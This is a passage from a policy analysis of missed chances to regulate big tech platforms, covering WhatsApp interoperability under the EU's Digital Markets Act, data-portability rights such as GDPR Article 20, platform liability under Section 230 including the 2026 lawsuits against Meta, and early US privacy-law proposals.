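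### WhatsApp opens to other apps

The messaging duty, which applies to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on interoperability. Any messaging service in the EU can ask to connect free of charge, and Meta must grant a reasonable request within three months. According to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*, the duty began with one-to-one messages in 2024, extended to group chats in September 2025 and will cover voice and video calls from September 2027. It covers only basic functions, and WhatsApp users have to opt in.

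Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named two small start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, as the first partners. The European Commission counts both as having launched in November 2025, but *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services* (Bourreau and Krämer, 2026) found that in December both still had only a waiting list. That paper, written for a Brussels think tank, received support from Apple, Google, Amazon and several regulators.

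On 4 December 2026, about 15 months after the deadline for group chats, Stan (2026) reported in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that WhatsApp's groups had opened to another service. Balsio, formerly BirdyChat, was the only partner ready to use them, though Meta said it expected others to follow soon. In a review published in April, the Commission thought it was too early to judge the duty's effect and gave no figures for how many people used the connections. The small number of partners is the best available measure of that effect, though a poor one.

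### Late, badly designed or unwanted?

Design clearly accounts for some of the weak result. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, objected in March 2025 that Meta's terms left out basic features. People on other apps could not edit or delete messages sent to WhatsApp, use more than four devices or easily see which contacts they could reach. BEREC blames the slow start on Meta's implementation and on the narrow duty in the law. Meta has little reason to make the connection attractive, just as AOL and Microsoft had little reason to help their competitors. In Meta's defence, its engineers describe even the basic functions as a technical challenge after almost two years of work (Meta, 2024). Each new feature also requires a new decision about whether competitors should get it.

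Some rivals don't want to connect even where the connection works. Signal and Threema, two established messaging apps that stress privacy, said before the DMA took effect that they would not connect, partly because WhatsApp would receive information about their users. They also have a commercial reason to refuse. In a 2021 German survey, 73 per cent of people who used messaging apps used more than one. Some install Signal only to reach particular friends. If they could reach those friends from WhatsApp, they might delete Signal, which would make it less useful for everyone who remained. In Bourreau and Krämer's model, a duty to connect weakens an established competitor in this way. A competitor with no users doesn't face this risk, which fits the kind of company that has signed up so far.

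The argument that people don't want interoperability is weaker than it looks. Few have ever been offered a version that works well, so they may not be able to tell a survey how much they would use it. WIK's *Study of interoperability tools in the digital single market*, written for the European Commission, found that a duty for social networks was technically feasible if carefully designed. But the Commission, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), cited the study's evidence of limited demand and greater technical difficulty, and said it was too early to extend the duty. The digital-rights group EFF objected that the duty would let people move to a network with better privacy and keep in touch with friends elsewhere.

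Acting late matters less in messaging than critics of late regulation would expect. The FCC acted when instant messaging was only a few years old, and it did not get AOL to connect with rivals either. WhatsApp's basic product has also changed little, so a duty to exchange messages still covers most of what people use it for. But waiting did make the engineering harder. Connecting WhatsApp to other services would have been fairly simple in 2012, when it ran on a modified version of the open messaging standard XMPP and had not yet introduced end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages. An early duty could also have made that encryption harder to add, because WhatsApp might have had to agree changes with its competitors. Most email still lacks end-to-end encryption, partly because thousands of independent providers would have to adopt the same system.

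Delay matters more for social networks. Requiring Facebook to exchange friends' posts with rivals would have covered most of what its users saw in 2010, but would cover only a small part of what they see now. In 2024, Meta's Threads, a network for short posts, voluntarily began connecting with Mastodon, a group of independently run servers. Posts from Mastodon still don't appear on Threads, while Mastodon's volunteer moderators have to handle posts from a far larger network.

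| Option | Liveness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make AOL connect before it offered video messaging | Adopted in 2001, lifted in 2003 | Small |
| Make Microsoft license its protocols | Adopted in 2002 | Small |
| Let outside software connect with the user's permission alone | Formally considered and rejected, by an appeals court in 2016 | Unknown |
| Make social networks connect with their rivals | Only discussed | Unknown |

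The effect of requiring social networks to connect with rivals is unknown because the results for AOL and WhatsApp can't simply be applied to Facebook in 2010. AOL could escape its condition by staying out of one new product, and WhatsApp's duty to connect came after most Europeans had joined. A full connection to Facebook would probably have helped a similar network that offered better privacy. It would have done much less for TikTok, which attracted people with videos from strangers and did not need access to their friends.

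## Letting users take their data elsewhere

Data portability, a user's ability to take their own data from one service to another, burdens a platform less than a permanent connection to its rivals, because the platform only has to hand over a copy. Google and Facebook built export tools before any law required them to, and people in the EU have had a legal right to portability since 2018. Governments could probably have introduced such a right earlier, with less opposition than most of the measures people now regret not taking, but it is much less clear that it would have done any good.

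A social network holds data that a user has typed or uploaded, such as her profile, posts, photos and messages. The company also records her activity, such as searches and log-ins, and uses those records to guess, for example, which ads might interest her. Moving photos mostly requires compatible file formats. Contacts are harder to move, because a friend's email address is also the friend's own data, and he may not want a company he has never heard of to have it.

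Copying a list of friends to another network doesn't move the friends there either. Suppose a woman uploads the email addresses of her 200 Facebook friends to one, which checks them against its members' addresses and shows her who has joined. If 5 per cent have, she finds 10 people and can at most invite the other 190. If 60 per cent have, she finds 120. The right to export contacts therefore helps people who join a big network more than people who join a small one.

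### Bloggers against Facebook

In September 2007 four people from the technology industry published a Bill of Rights for Users of the Social Web. They included the blogger Robert Scoble and Joseph Smarr of Plaxo, a company that kept people's address books up to date across programs. They claimed that users own their profiles, their lists of connections and the things they post, and have the right to let outside sites use them.

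Chris Messina, who had proposed the Twitter hashtag two weeks earlier, sympathised but preferred to call the document a manifesto, since nobody could enforce it. He noted that companies such as Plaxo would profit from it and that large networks had no reason to help people leave. He also doubted that most people had the problem, since, unlike him and the people behind the manifesto, they did not join every new network and have many friends on each.

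No authority could have imposed their demands in 2007. American law gave people no general right to their data. The EU's 1995 directive let Europeans ask a company for a copy, but did not require the copy to be in a format another service could read.

On 3 January 2008 Facebook's software disabled Scoble's account after he ran a Plaxo program that copied the names, birthdays and email addresses of his 5,000 Facebook friends, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who Owns Your Friends?* (2008). Scoble admitted breaking Facebook's terms, and Facebook soon let him back in. Smarr complained that Facebook itself copied contacts from Gmail and Hotmail "a zillion times a day", as Boulton (2008) reported in *Who Owns Your Social Data?*. Dave Morin, a Facebook manager, answered that Scoble's friends had let him see their data but had not agreed to let it go somewhere they couldn't control. Both complaints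 were fair, but Facebook was importing contacts from other services while stopping users from exporting contacts from Facebook.

Within a week, Facebook, Google and Plaxo all joined the DataPortability Project, a volunteer group working on shared technical standards (Boulton, 2008, *Google, Facebook, Plaxo Bring Social Cred to DataPortability*). They had no obligation to adopt the standards it designed. In May 2008, Facebook announced Connect, which let people use their Facebook identity and friends on other websites while Facebook kept control of the data. The DataPortability Project had become inactive by 2016.

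### The dispute over contacts

In November 2010 Google tried to get other services to let users export their contacts to Google. It changed its terms so that only services that allowed this could import Gmail contacts automatically. *Google draws line in the sand on Facebook* (Weintraub, 2010) described the change as aimed directly at Facebook. Facebook got round it by asking new users to download their Gmail contacts to their computers and upload the file by hand. Google then showed people who tried this a message asking whether they really wanted to take their contacts to a service that wouldn't let them export them again.

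Reitman and Hofmann, writing for EFF, thought commercial advantage might be driving both companies. Google was rumoured to be planning a social network, and Facebook was launching a messaging service. Later that month Facebook agreed to let users export their friends' new @facebook.com addresses, but nothing else. A rival could then reach those friends only through Facebook. BetaNews' *Moving to Google+?* (2011) reports that in July 2011, just after Google opened its social network, Google+, a developer said Facebook had started removing friends' email addresses from profiles to disable his export tool.

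Facebook gave privacy as its reason, but it had already made private deals that let Hotmail and Yahoo Mail users import their friends' details, according to eWeek's *Google Pressures Facebook over Data Portability*. It also let apps read information about the friends of anyone who installed them, as EFF pointed out in October 2010. One such app later collected data on as many as 87 million people, and that data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The scandal makes Facebook's concern for friends' privacy hard to believe, but it also shows the harm a careless portability rule could have caused. EFF proposed a reasonable compromise that would have let people export the contact details of friends who had not opted out.

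Antitrust law offered the authorities no obvious way to order companies to let users take their data elsewhere. Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in November 2012 that his department had never handled a case in which a company used personal data to break competition law. He thought one could arise if customers couldn't switch because they couldn't take their data with them. In Almunia (2012), *Competition and personal data protection*, he left open whether regulation or competition policy should deal with that problem. Advertisers gained more data portability than users did, through promises Google made to the FTC in 2013.

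### Export tools and a missed request to the FTC

Facebook had introduced its own export tool, Download Your Information, in October 2010. It produced a single file with a user's posts, photos, videos, events and private messages, and a list of friends' names without contact details. People could now leave with all their content but not their network, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook's Latest Changes Put More Control in Your Hands*. Google released a similar tool, Takeout, on the day it began testing Google+.

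The FTC had one opportunity to go further. In late 2011 it proposed a settlement with Facebook over deceptive privacy practices and asked for public comments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) recommended requiring Facebook to give users all the data it kept about them. Facebook expanded its archive in April 2012, but Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who campaigned against the company, counted only 39 of 84 categories of data in it, according to EPIC's *Facebook Offers Revised “Download Your Information” Option* (2012). The FTC made the settlement final that August without the requirement. Full access would have let users see more of what Facebook knew about them, but it wouldn't have helped them move, because no comparable network was ready to accept the file.

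### Britain's midata

In 2011 the British government launched midata, a voluntary scheme in which companies would give customers their own records in a reusable form, mainly to help them find cheaper energy, phone or bank deals. Google signed up, but the work concentrated on household bills. An Act of 2013 allowed ministers to compel energy suppliers, mobile networks and banks to release such records, and to add other industries by regulation. Ministers could in principle have added social networks, but the Act covered records of customers' transactions, and a list of friends hardly counts as one. After a review in 2014, the government decided against compulsion.

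From 2015 Britain's large banks let customers download a year of transactions, but few people did. A customer had to download the file, upload it to a comparison website and repeat the process once the data was out of date. In 2016 the competition authority, the CMA, ordered the nine largest banks to build permanent connections through which customers could choose to share their data with other companies. This system, Open Banking, had more than 10 million active users by 2024. Most of them use it for budgeting and payments, and relatively few use it to change banks.

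### Article 20

The European Commission put a right to data portability in its draft data protection law in January 2012. Consumer groups backed it, and BEUC, their federation in Brussels, argued that it would help new companies enter markets (BEUC, 2013). The law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), passed in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. By then, Facebook had more than twice as many monthly users as when the draft came out.

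Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", and to pass it to another company. The first company must send it directly where that is technically feasible. Regulators' guidance treats data that a company observes, such as search history, as provided by the user, but not what the company infers from that data.

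The law's only rule on friends' data is that portability must not harm other people's rights. The guidance is fairly generous on this point. It would let someone export call records that show other people's phone numbers, according to *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things* (Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley, 2018). But the law doesn't require any company to accept imported data or make its systems work with another's.

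eupinions' *At least some in the EU know their digital rights* reported that half of respondents to a 2019 survey for the Commission had heard of the right to move their data between providers. Between 6 and 19 per cent, depending on the country, said they had used it. The usage figures are surprisingly high, and some respondents may have been thinking of changing phone company. In a 2020 survey of 995 Germans, only about a quarter knew of the right, and it was the least known and hardest to understand of their GDPR rights (bidt's *Data portability between online services*). A quarter of respondents wanted to leave a service but hadn't. The main obstacles were the potential loss of contacts, data and content, little knowledge of the alternatives and little experience of switching.

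*The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (Wong and Henderson, 2019) describes data portability requests that Wong filed with 230 organisations as an ordinary customer. The organisations completed 172 of them, or 74.8 per cent, but not always in a format that met the legal standard.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024) followed 129 online services for three years and counted a service as compliant if it sent complete data on time and in a suitable format.

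| Result | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable file format | 41% | 41% | 36% |
| Fully compliant | 31% | 29% | 33% |

Only 16 per cent of the services complied every year. In 2020, 70 per cent of the services in a slightly larger group had no way to import data from elsewhere, and only three of those had added one by 2022. Each year, between 21 and 30 services sent the data without asking for proof of identity beyond the email address. So a right meant to give people control over their data also made it easier for a thief with access to someone's email to collect their data from other services. The sample over-represents services popular in Germany, but there is no obvious reason to expect others to do better.

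Nobody seems to have measured whether Article 20 has led people to switch services or helped new ones enter. Economists have studied what the GDPR did to apps, investment and tracking, but portability took effect on the same day as the rest of the law, so those studies can't isolate its effect. A large effect is unlikely because so few services can read an imported file.

### Why phone numbers were different

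A portability rule had already worked well in the phone industry. In 1996 Congress required local phone companies to let customers keep their numbers, and the FCC extended the duty to mobile companies, which had to comply from November 2003. The economist Minjung Park found that within seven months of the mobile rule taking effect, average prices had fallen by about 1 per cent on plans with the fewest minutes and by nearly 7 per cent on those with the most. Sean Lyons compared many countries and found that number portability increased switching and lowered prices only where a transfer took five days or less.

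Phone number portability worked because phone networks already connected to one another. A customer who switched carriers could still call everyone she knew, and her friends didn't even have to know she had switched. Keeping her number was enough. A Facebook user who exports her friends' names can't message those friends from another social network unless they join it too.

Even so, easier switching didn't always help small phone companies. Mengze Shi and colleagues argued in 2006, drawing on Hong Kong's experience, that it can help the largest network if that network charges less for calls between its own customers.

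### Continuous access under the Digital Markets Act

Since March 2024 the DMA has required the largest platforms to provide portability continuously, in real time and free of charge, including to other companies that a user authorises. Google now lets such companies request new data every day, week or month. Meta lets users schedule repeated transfers. These recurring transfers remove the chore that made midata's bank files unattractive.

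The early results are small. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports "thousands" of people using the tools, on platforms with hundreds of millions of European users, and about 40 companies connected to them. The companies it names don't appear to include a rival social network or search engine. One, Fabric, organises people's data so that they can share it with other apps and AI agents. These businesses may be useful, but they add to the big platforms rather than replace them. The Commission partly blames low awareness for the small results and promises to publicise the tools.

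Data portability is more promising for phones. Apple and Google are building a way to move messages, photos, passwords and app data between iPhones and Android phones, and released a test version in December 2025. People can switch phones without persuading their friends to switch too, so changing phones resembles number portability much more than leaving Facebook does.

### Can portability help the largest companies?

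Some critics think a right to portability can strengthen the companies it is meant to weaken. When the EU was debating its draft, the legal scholars Peter Swire and Yianni Lagos objected that a universal duty costs a small company proportionately more. Users may also hand over more data if they believe they can get it back. Big platforms can also benefit by importing data from other services. Facebook, for example, used Gmail contacts to help new users find their friends straight away while it was still growing.

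Syrmoudis and colleagues found some support for this. More popular services complied more often and exported more kinds of data, and the researchers concluded that large companies could strengthen their position while complying generously. That conclusion goes further than their results, because compliance makes it easier for users to leave, and popularity had no significant effect on whether a service accepted imports over the three years. The objection about cost is stronger, but a size threshold like the one in the DMA addresses it. Start-ups such as Instagram and Vine also valued access to users' contacts, which they had until Twitter and Facebook cut them off.

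In *Data Portability Revisited* (2025), Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that current law mainly serves the companies that hold the data. They want people to keep their data in a secure space of their own and let services use it there. One of them co-founded a personal-data company and so has an interest in the idea. Their proposal would not move a user's friends to a new service either.

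Google+ is the best evidence of how much a rival would have gained if Facebook had been required to let users export their contacts. Google had the Gmail contacts of a huge number of people and promoted the network across its products, yet people hardly used it. When Google announced the closure in 2018, it said 90 per cent of visits lasted less than five seconds. A smaller company with better ideas might have made more of those contacts, but a lack of contacts was clearly not Google's main problem.

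| Option | Who could have required it | Liveness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Facebook users all their own data | The FTC, in its 2012 settlement | Formally considered and rejected | Small |
| Let users export friends' contact details | Nobody with a clear power | Only discussed | Small |
| Give customers reusable records through midata | British ministers, by compulsion after 2013 | Adopted in 2011 as a voluntary scheme | Small |
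| Create a general right to portability | EU lawmakers | Formally proposed in 2012, adopted in 2016 | Small |

An earlier Article 20 would have applied to Facebook when its users spent more of their time there keeping up with friends, but they still couldn't have brought those friends to another service. Waiting may have made one kind of portability more useful. Video apps now choose what to show based on a person's viewing history, which she can export without taking anyone else's data. A rival that imported it could, in principle, make good recommendations from the first day.

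## Making platforms liable for what users post

Some people would rely on the courts to make platforms behave better, rather than connecting Facebook with rivals and hoping that competition does so. A platform that had to pay for the damage its users' posts cause would have a reason to prevent that damage. Congress mostly ruled out such liability in 1996 with Section 230, the law that Senator Graham blamed for leaving a bereaved mother unable to sue.

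### The American and European rules

Congress passed Section 230 partly in reaction to a 1995 court ruling. A New York judge had held Prodigy, an online service, responsible for a user's defamatory message about a brokerage firm because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and removing material in good faith doesn't make a service liable. The law's protection doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and copyright owners have had their own system of takedown notices since 1998.

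In 1997 an appeals court decided that the shield holds even when a service knows about the post. Someone had posted ads on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and the ads gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, which he said was slow to act. The court ruled that he couldn't sue AOL, reasoning that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

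The European Union accepted that risk. Under its E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosts users' posts is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it takes the content down quickly once it learns of it. Governments may not require the company to monitor everything users post. So if a stranger falsely accuses a restaurant owner of poisoning customers, an American owner can sue only the stranger, while a European owner can also notify the platform and sue it if it leaves the post up.

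### What a liable platform does

Suppose an average post earns a platform one cent, and one post in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000. Liability then costs five cents a post, so the platform loses four cents on each. Suppose also that a filter can find the riskiest 1 per cent of posts, which include 90 per cent of those that would lead to lawsuits. Deleting them cuts the cost to half a cent a post and makes the platform profitable again. But the platform deletes 10,000 of every million posts to avoid an average of 0.9 lawsuits, so almost everything it deletes was harmless.

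The platform could also check users' identities. This deters some offenders and lets victims sue the right person, but it drives away people with good reasons to stay anonymous. If the lawsuits mostly come from one part of the site, such as dating ads, the platform could close that part.

Under the European rule, platforms aren't liable for posts nobody complains about. But after a complaint, a post worth one cent to the platform doesn't justify paying a lawyer for five minutes to check it, so the platform has a reason to remove it. In 2004 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, posted a text from 1871 with ten internet providers and then complained, under a false name, that it infringed copyright. Seven took it down, although the copyright had expired long before.

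Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who used to work for Google, told a Senate hearing on Section 230 in March 2026 that companies send false complaints about their competitors and that governments send false complaints too. She also expects liability to hurt small platforms most. She cited Veoh, a video site much like YouTube that won its lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. Because the suit was over copyright, Veoh's bankruptcy is evidence of what litigation costs under a notice rule.

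Large platforms don't always delete posts on demand. A German law of 2017 allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal posts. In the first half of 2018, Twitter removed 11 per cent of the posts people reported under the law, and YouTube 27 per cent. Both could afford to employ reviewers, and the law punished a pattern of failure rather than single mistakes.

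### Proposals from 2005 to 2015

American courts narrowed Section 230's protection slightly. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them on the answers. Housing groups in California sued it for discrimination. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled by eight votes to three that the site had helped to create the unlawful content by requiring those answers, so Section 230 did not protect it for that content. The site remained protected for what users wrote in an open comments box. The housing groups lost anyway in 2012, when the court decided that fair housing law doesn't cover the choice of a flatmate.

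The ruling gave later courts a usable test, which was whether a site contributed to what made the content illegal. Few large platforms failed it, because they gave users a blank text box to fill in.

Scholars wanted further changes to the law. In 2007 Mark Lemley argued for replacing the separate American rules on copyright, trademarks and other content with one uniform safe harbour. In 2009 Danielle Citron proposed that sites should owe a duty of care to people whom online mobs attack. She later proposed a narrower change aimed at sites that encourage stalking or the posting of intimate images without consent. Neither scholar's proposals became a bill in those years, so they count as only discussed.

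State attorneys general came closer in July 2013, when 47 of them asked Congress to add the words "or State" to Section 230's exception for federal criminal law. Their main target was Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried many ads for prostitution, some of them offering children for sex. Federal judges had blocked laws against such ads in Washington and Tennessee, partly because of Section 230. The change would have exposed every website to the criminal codes of 50 states, some of which still made defamation a crime. Congress never voted on the request. In 2015 it made knowingly advertising sex trafficking a federal crime, which required no change to Section 230.

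The European Commission announced in January 2012 that it would work on common rules for "notice and action", the steps a platform must take after a complaint. The 2000 directive didn't specify what a valid complaint had to contain, how fast a platform had to respond or whether the person who wrote the post could object. The Commission consulted the public that summer and was still assessing its options in 2013, but it proposed nothing. It returned to the subject in 2020, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 answered most of these questions. The delay lasted about ten years, but the EU did not lose its chance, because the 2022 law does much the same job as an earlier one would have done.

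### The exception for sex trafficking

Congress removed part of platforms' legal immunity for user posts in 2018 with a law known as FOSTA, which passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2. FOSTA allows state prosecutors and trafficking victims to take platforms to court in some cases, and makes it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The law resembles what the attorneys general asked for in 2013, but is limited to one subject. The margins suggest that their request had a better chance than it seemed to. However, the votes followed a 2017 Senate investigation report that Backpage had edited ads to hide signs of crime, evidence Congress did not have in 2013.

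Platforms reacted much as the arithmetic predicts. Two days after the Senate vote, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its American personals section, including ads from people only looking for a date, saying it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Reddit banned several forums about escorts. Facebook, which could afford lawyers and moderators, had supported the bill.

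Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Justice Department had brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such platforms between 2014 and 2020, and only one under FOSTA. Prosecutors told the auditors that older laws worked well. The FBI had seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA, and the government charged its owners under laws on money laundering and racketeering-related travel. The auditors found that the market had then split among many sites, some abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

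Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, surveyed 98 people who sold sex online. In its 2020 report, 72 per cent said FOSTA had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used websites to screen clients before meeting them. The sample was small and the participants volunteered. The survey also can't separate the effects of FOSTA from those of Backpage's closure in the same month. Still, the evidence that the law harmed sex workers is better than the evidence that it reduced trafficking.

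The same thing had happened on a smaller scale. Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from attorneys general, without any new law, and many of the ads moved to Backpage.

### Suing over design

While Congress argued over content, lawyers looked for claims that didn't depend on what users posted. Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour, and their parents said one of them had been using the filter. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the parents sue Snap, the app's owner, for negligent design. They were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and Snap could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anyone's posts.

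The verdict in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026 extended that idea to the feed. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling to get around Section 230, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarded Kaley $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July. Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app. YouTube had argued that it isn't social media, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

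Meta's main legal argument is that Kaley was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some merit, because an endless feed of dull posts would hook nobody, whereas Snapchat's filter was dangerous whatever anyone posted. Kaley's side can answer that Meta could have put a stopping point in the feed without reading or deleting any posts. Judges have disagreed about this. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits, ruled that Section 230 barred claims over the endless feed and the lack of default time limits, but she let others proceed, such as those over weak parental controls. In August 2026 a federal appeals court allowed about 2,400 suits to continue but did not decide what Section 230 covers (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

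New Mexico avoided much of this difficulty by suing over what Meta itself had told the public. On 24 March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to improve its age checks, limit how long under-17s can use its apps and handle reports of child sexual abuse better. Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes that the state relied on a 1970 consumer law. Meta said it would appeal. In October a judge in a separate case ordered Meta to pay the state another $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*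 (2026).

Most other states settled. Their joint suit combined consumer law with a federal law against collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, and the trial was in its second week when Meta agreed terms on 26 August. Gonzalez Rogers approved them within hours. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists what Meta has to change for users under 18:

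- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications during school hours or at night, by default
- no counts of likes and no cosmetic-surgery filters
- the option of a feed that no algorithm personalises

An independent auditor will report on whether Meta complies.

Meta puts the settlement at $18 billion and the states put it at $17 billion. The difference is apparently a large award to Texas (Ortutay and Chan 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). About 30 per cent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and together paying the same amount. Meta would pay over ten years, so even the full $18 billion would be less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue per year. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, and individuals and school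 districts can still sue (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*). Meta has since settled with another plaintiff in Los Angeles during jury selection, leaving Snap to face that trial alone (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

The settlement includes default time limits, which Gonzalez Rogers had said in 2023 that families could not sue over. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told Michigan Public that some of the changes would also have been hard to achieve through legislation (*Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026).

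### Could they have won in 2012?

Families did sue earlier. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected a suit by the mother of a girl who had joined MySpace at 13 by claiming to be 18 and was later assaulted by a man she met there. The mother argued that MySpace should have checked ages, but the court said she was really suing over what users had said to each other. In 2009 a California appeals court in Los Angeles rejected similar claims by four other families, who wanted age checks and private profiles by default. If Kaley's lawyers had sued in 2012, they would have faced that precedent. The Snapchat ruling that gave them a way around it came nine years later.

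They would also have had much less to complain about. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, and YouTube began playing the next video automatically around 2015. In 2012, 37 per cent of American teenagers had a smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center. Kaley was about six that year, the age at which she started watching YouTube, according to her lawyer's testimony in Lennett (2026), *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*. The most damaging documents also came later. Her lawyer cited an internal estimate that more than four million American children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015. The states began their investigation after the *Wall Street Journal* published Meta's internal research on teenage girls in 2021. Scientists still disagree about how much harm social media does. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023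 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

A suit like New Mexico's was more realistic in 2012, because Section 230 has never protected a company's own false statements and the consumer law was already 42 years old. *Consumer Reports* had estimated in 2011 that 7.5 million American children under 13 used Facebook, despite its ban. But the state would have had to prove that Facebook knew more than it admitted, which was harder because the children had given false birth dates. In January 2008, attorneys general from 49 states, led by Roy Cooper of North Carolina and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, had announced an agreement in which MySpace promised to make the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default and to look into age checks. Facebook made similar promises that May. Neither company paid a fine, and promises like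 these were roughly what the states could get without internal documents.

Section 230 helps to explain why the plaintiffs in these cases had no internal documents. Plaintiffs usually get a company's files only after a judge refuses to dismiss the case, and judges used Section 230 to dismiss these cases at the start. If the families who sued MySpace had been allowed to continue, lawyers would have begun reading internal emails more than ten years earlier than they did. Platforms might then have designed their products more carefully. They might also have stopped studying the harm to teenagers, since the research would have become evidence against them.

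| Option | Liveness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold sites liable for illegal content they help to create | Adopted by an appeals court in 2008 | Small |
| Apply state criminal law to platforms | Formally proposed in 2013 but never decided | Small |
| Set common EU rules for handling complaints | Only discussed in 2012 and 2013, adopted in 2022 | Small |
| Replace Section 230 with a notice rule | Only discussed | Small |
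| Let families sue over missing safety features | Formally considered and rejected, by appeals courts in 2008 and 2009 | Modest |

Europe's experience is the best evidence that a notice rule would have changed little in the United States. Europe had such a rule throughout the period and ended up with the same dominant platforms and many of the same complaints about them. American juries award far larger sums, though, so an American notice rule would probably have led platforms to delete more than they did in Europe.

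The design suits are the clearest case so far of a chance that stayed open. The states used laws that had existed for decades, and they won more in 2026 than they could have in 2012 because by then they had the evidence. If the juries were right about the harm, the delay still did a lot of damage, since a time limit that starts in 2026 doesn't help people who were teenagers in 2016. The result isn't secure. If the higher courts accept Meta's reading of Section 230, families will lose most of the claims about feeds, and only Congress could restore them. Such a ruling would be much less of a threat to the states' settlement and to claims based on a company's own false statements.

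## A general privacy law for the United States

New Mexico could win $25 billion from Meta over privacy because Facebook had misled people about what it did with their data. A company that promises its users little faces less legal risk. Federal laws protect some kinds of data, such as medical records, but for most of what Americans do online the main rule is the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A general privacy law would require companies to give people certain protections whether or not the companies had promised them. In 2000, the FTC first asked Congress to write such rules for the internet.

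### The FTC's request and the attacks of September 2001

Early in 2000 the FTC's staff checked a random sample of 335 busy American websites, nearly all of which collected personal data. They assessed whether each site told people what it collected, gave them a choice about further uses, let them see and correct their data, and kept it secure. Only 20 per cent of the sites that collected personal data did all four, even partly. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) asked Congress to make these practices compulsory for commercial websites aimed at consumers. It cited a survey in which 82 per cent of people from online households wanted the government to regulate how companies used personal data.

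The commissioners approved the request by three votes to two. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to giving up on self-regulation. The Clinton White House did not back a general law either. Swire, who was the administration's chief counsellor for privacy, recalls in *The Second Wave of Global Privacy Protection* that it feared unintended consequences because so few people had experience of writing or following such rules.

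Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard scholar and critic of "surveillance capitalism", blames the 11 September 2001 attacks for ending the effort. She told a Maryland state council that within 24 hours the conversation in Congress had turned from protecting privacy to gathering information, according to UMGC Global Media Center's *Surveillance Technology Expert Issues Dire Warning About Tech Company Power* (2022). Swire gives a similar account. He thought an internet privacy law was "a distinct possibility" in 2001, before security became the priority.

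The dates only partly fit this explanation. In October 2001 Timothy Muris, whom President George W. Bush had made chairman of the FTC that June, said it was too soon for a law. The FTC announced that he had spent four months preparing his plan, so he had begun well before the attacks. He was also cautious because of a 1999 law that had made banks send their customers privacy notices. "Acres of trees died", he said, to produce notices that people could barely understand (Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda*). David O'Brien of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Fortune (2021) that Washington had already chosen in the 1990s to let the industry regulate itself.

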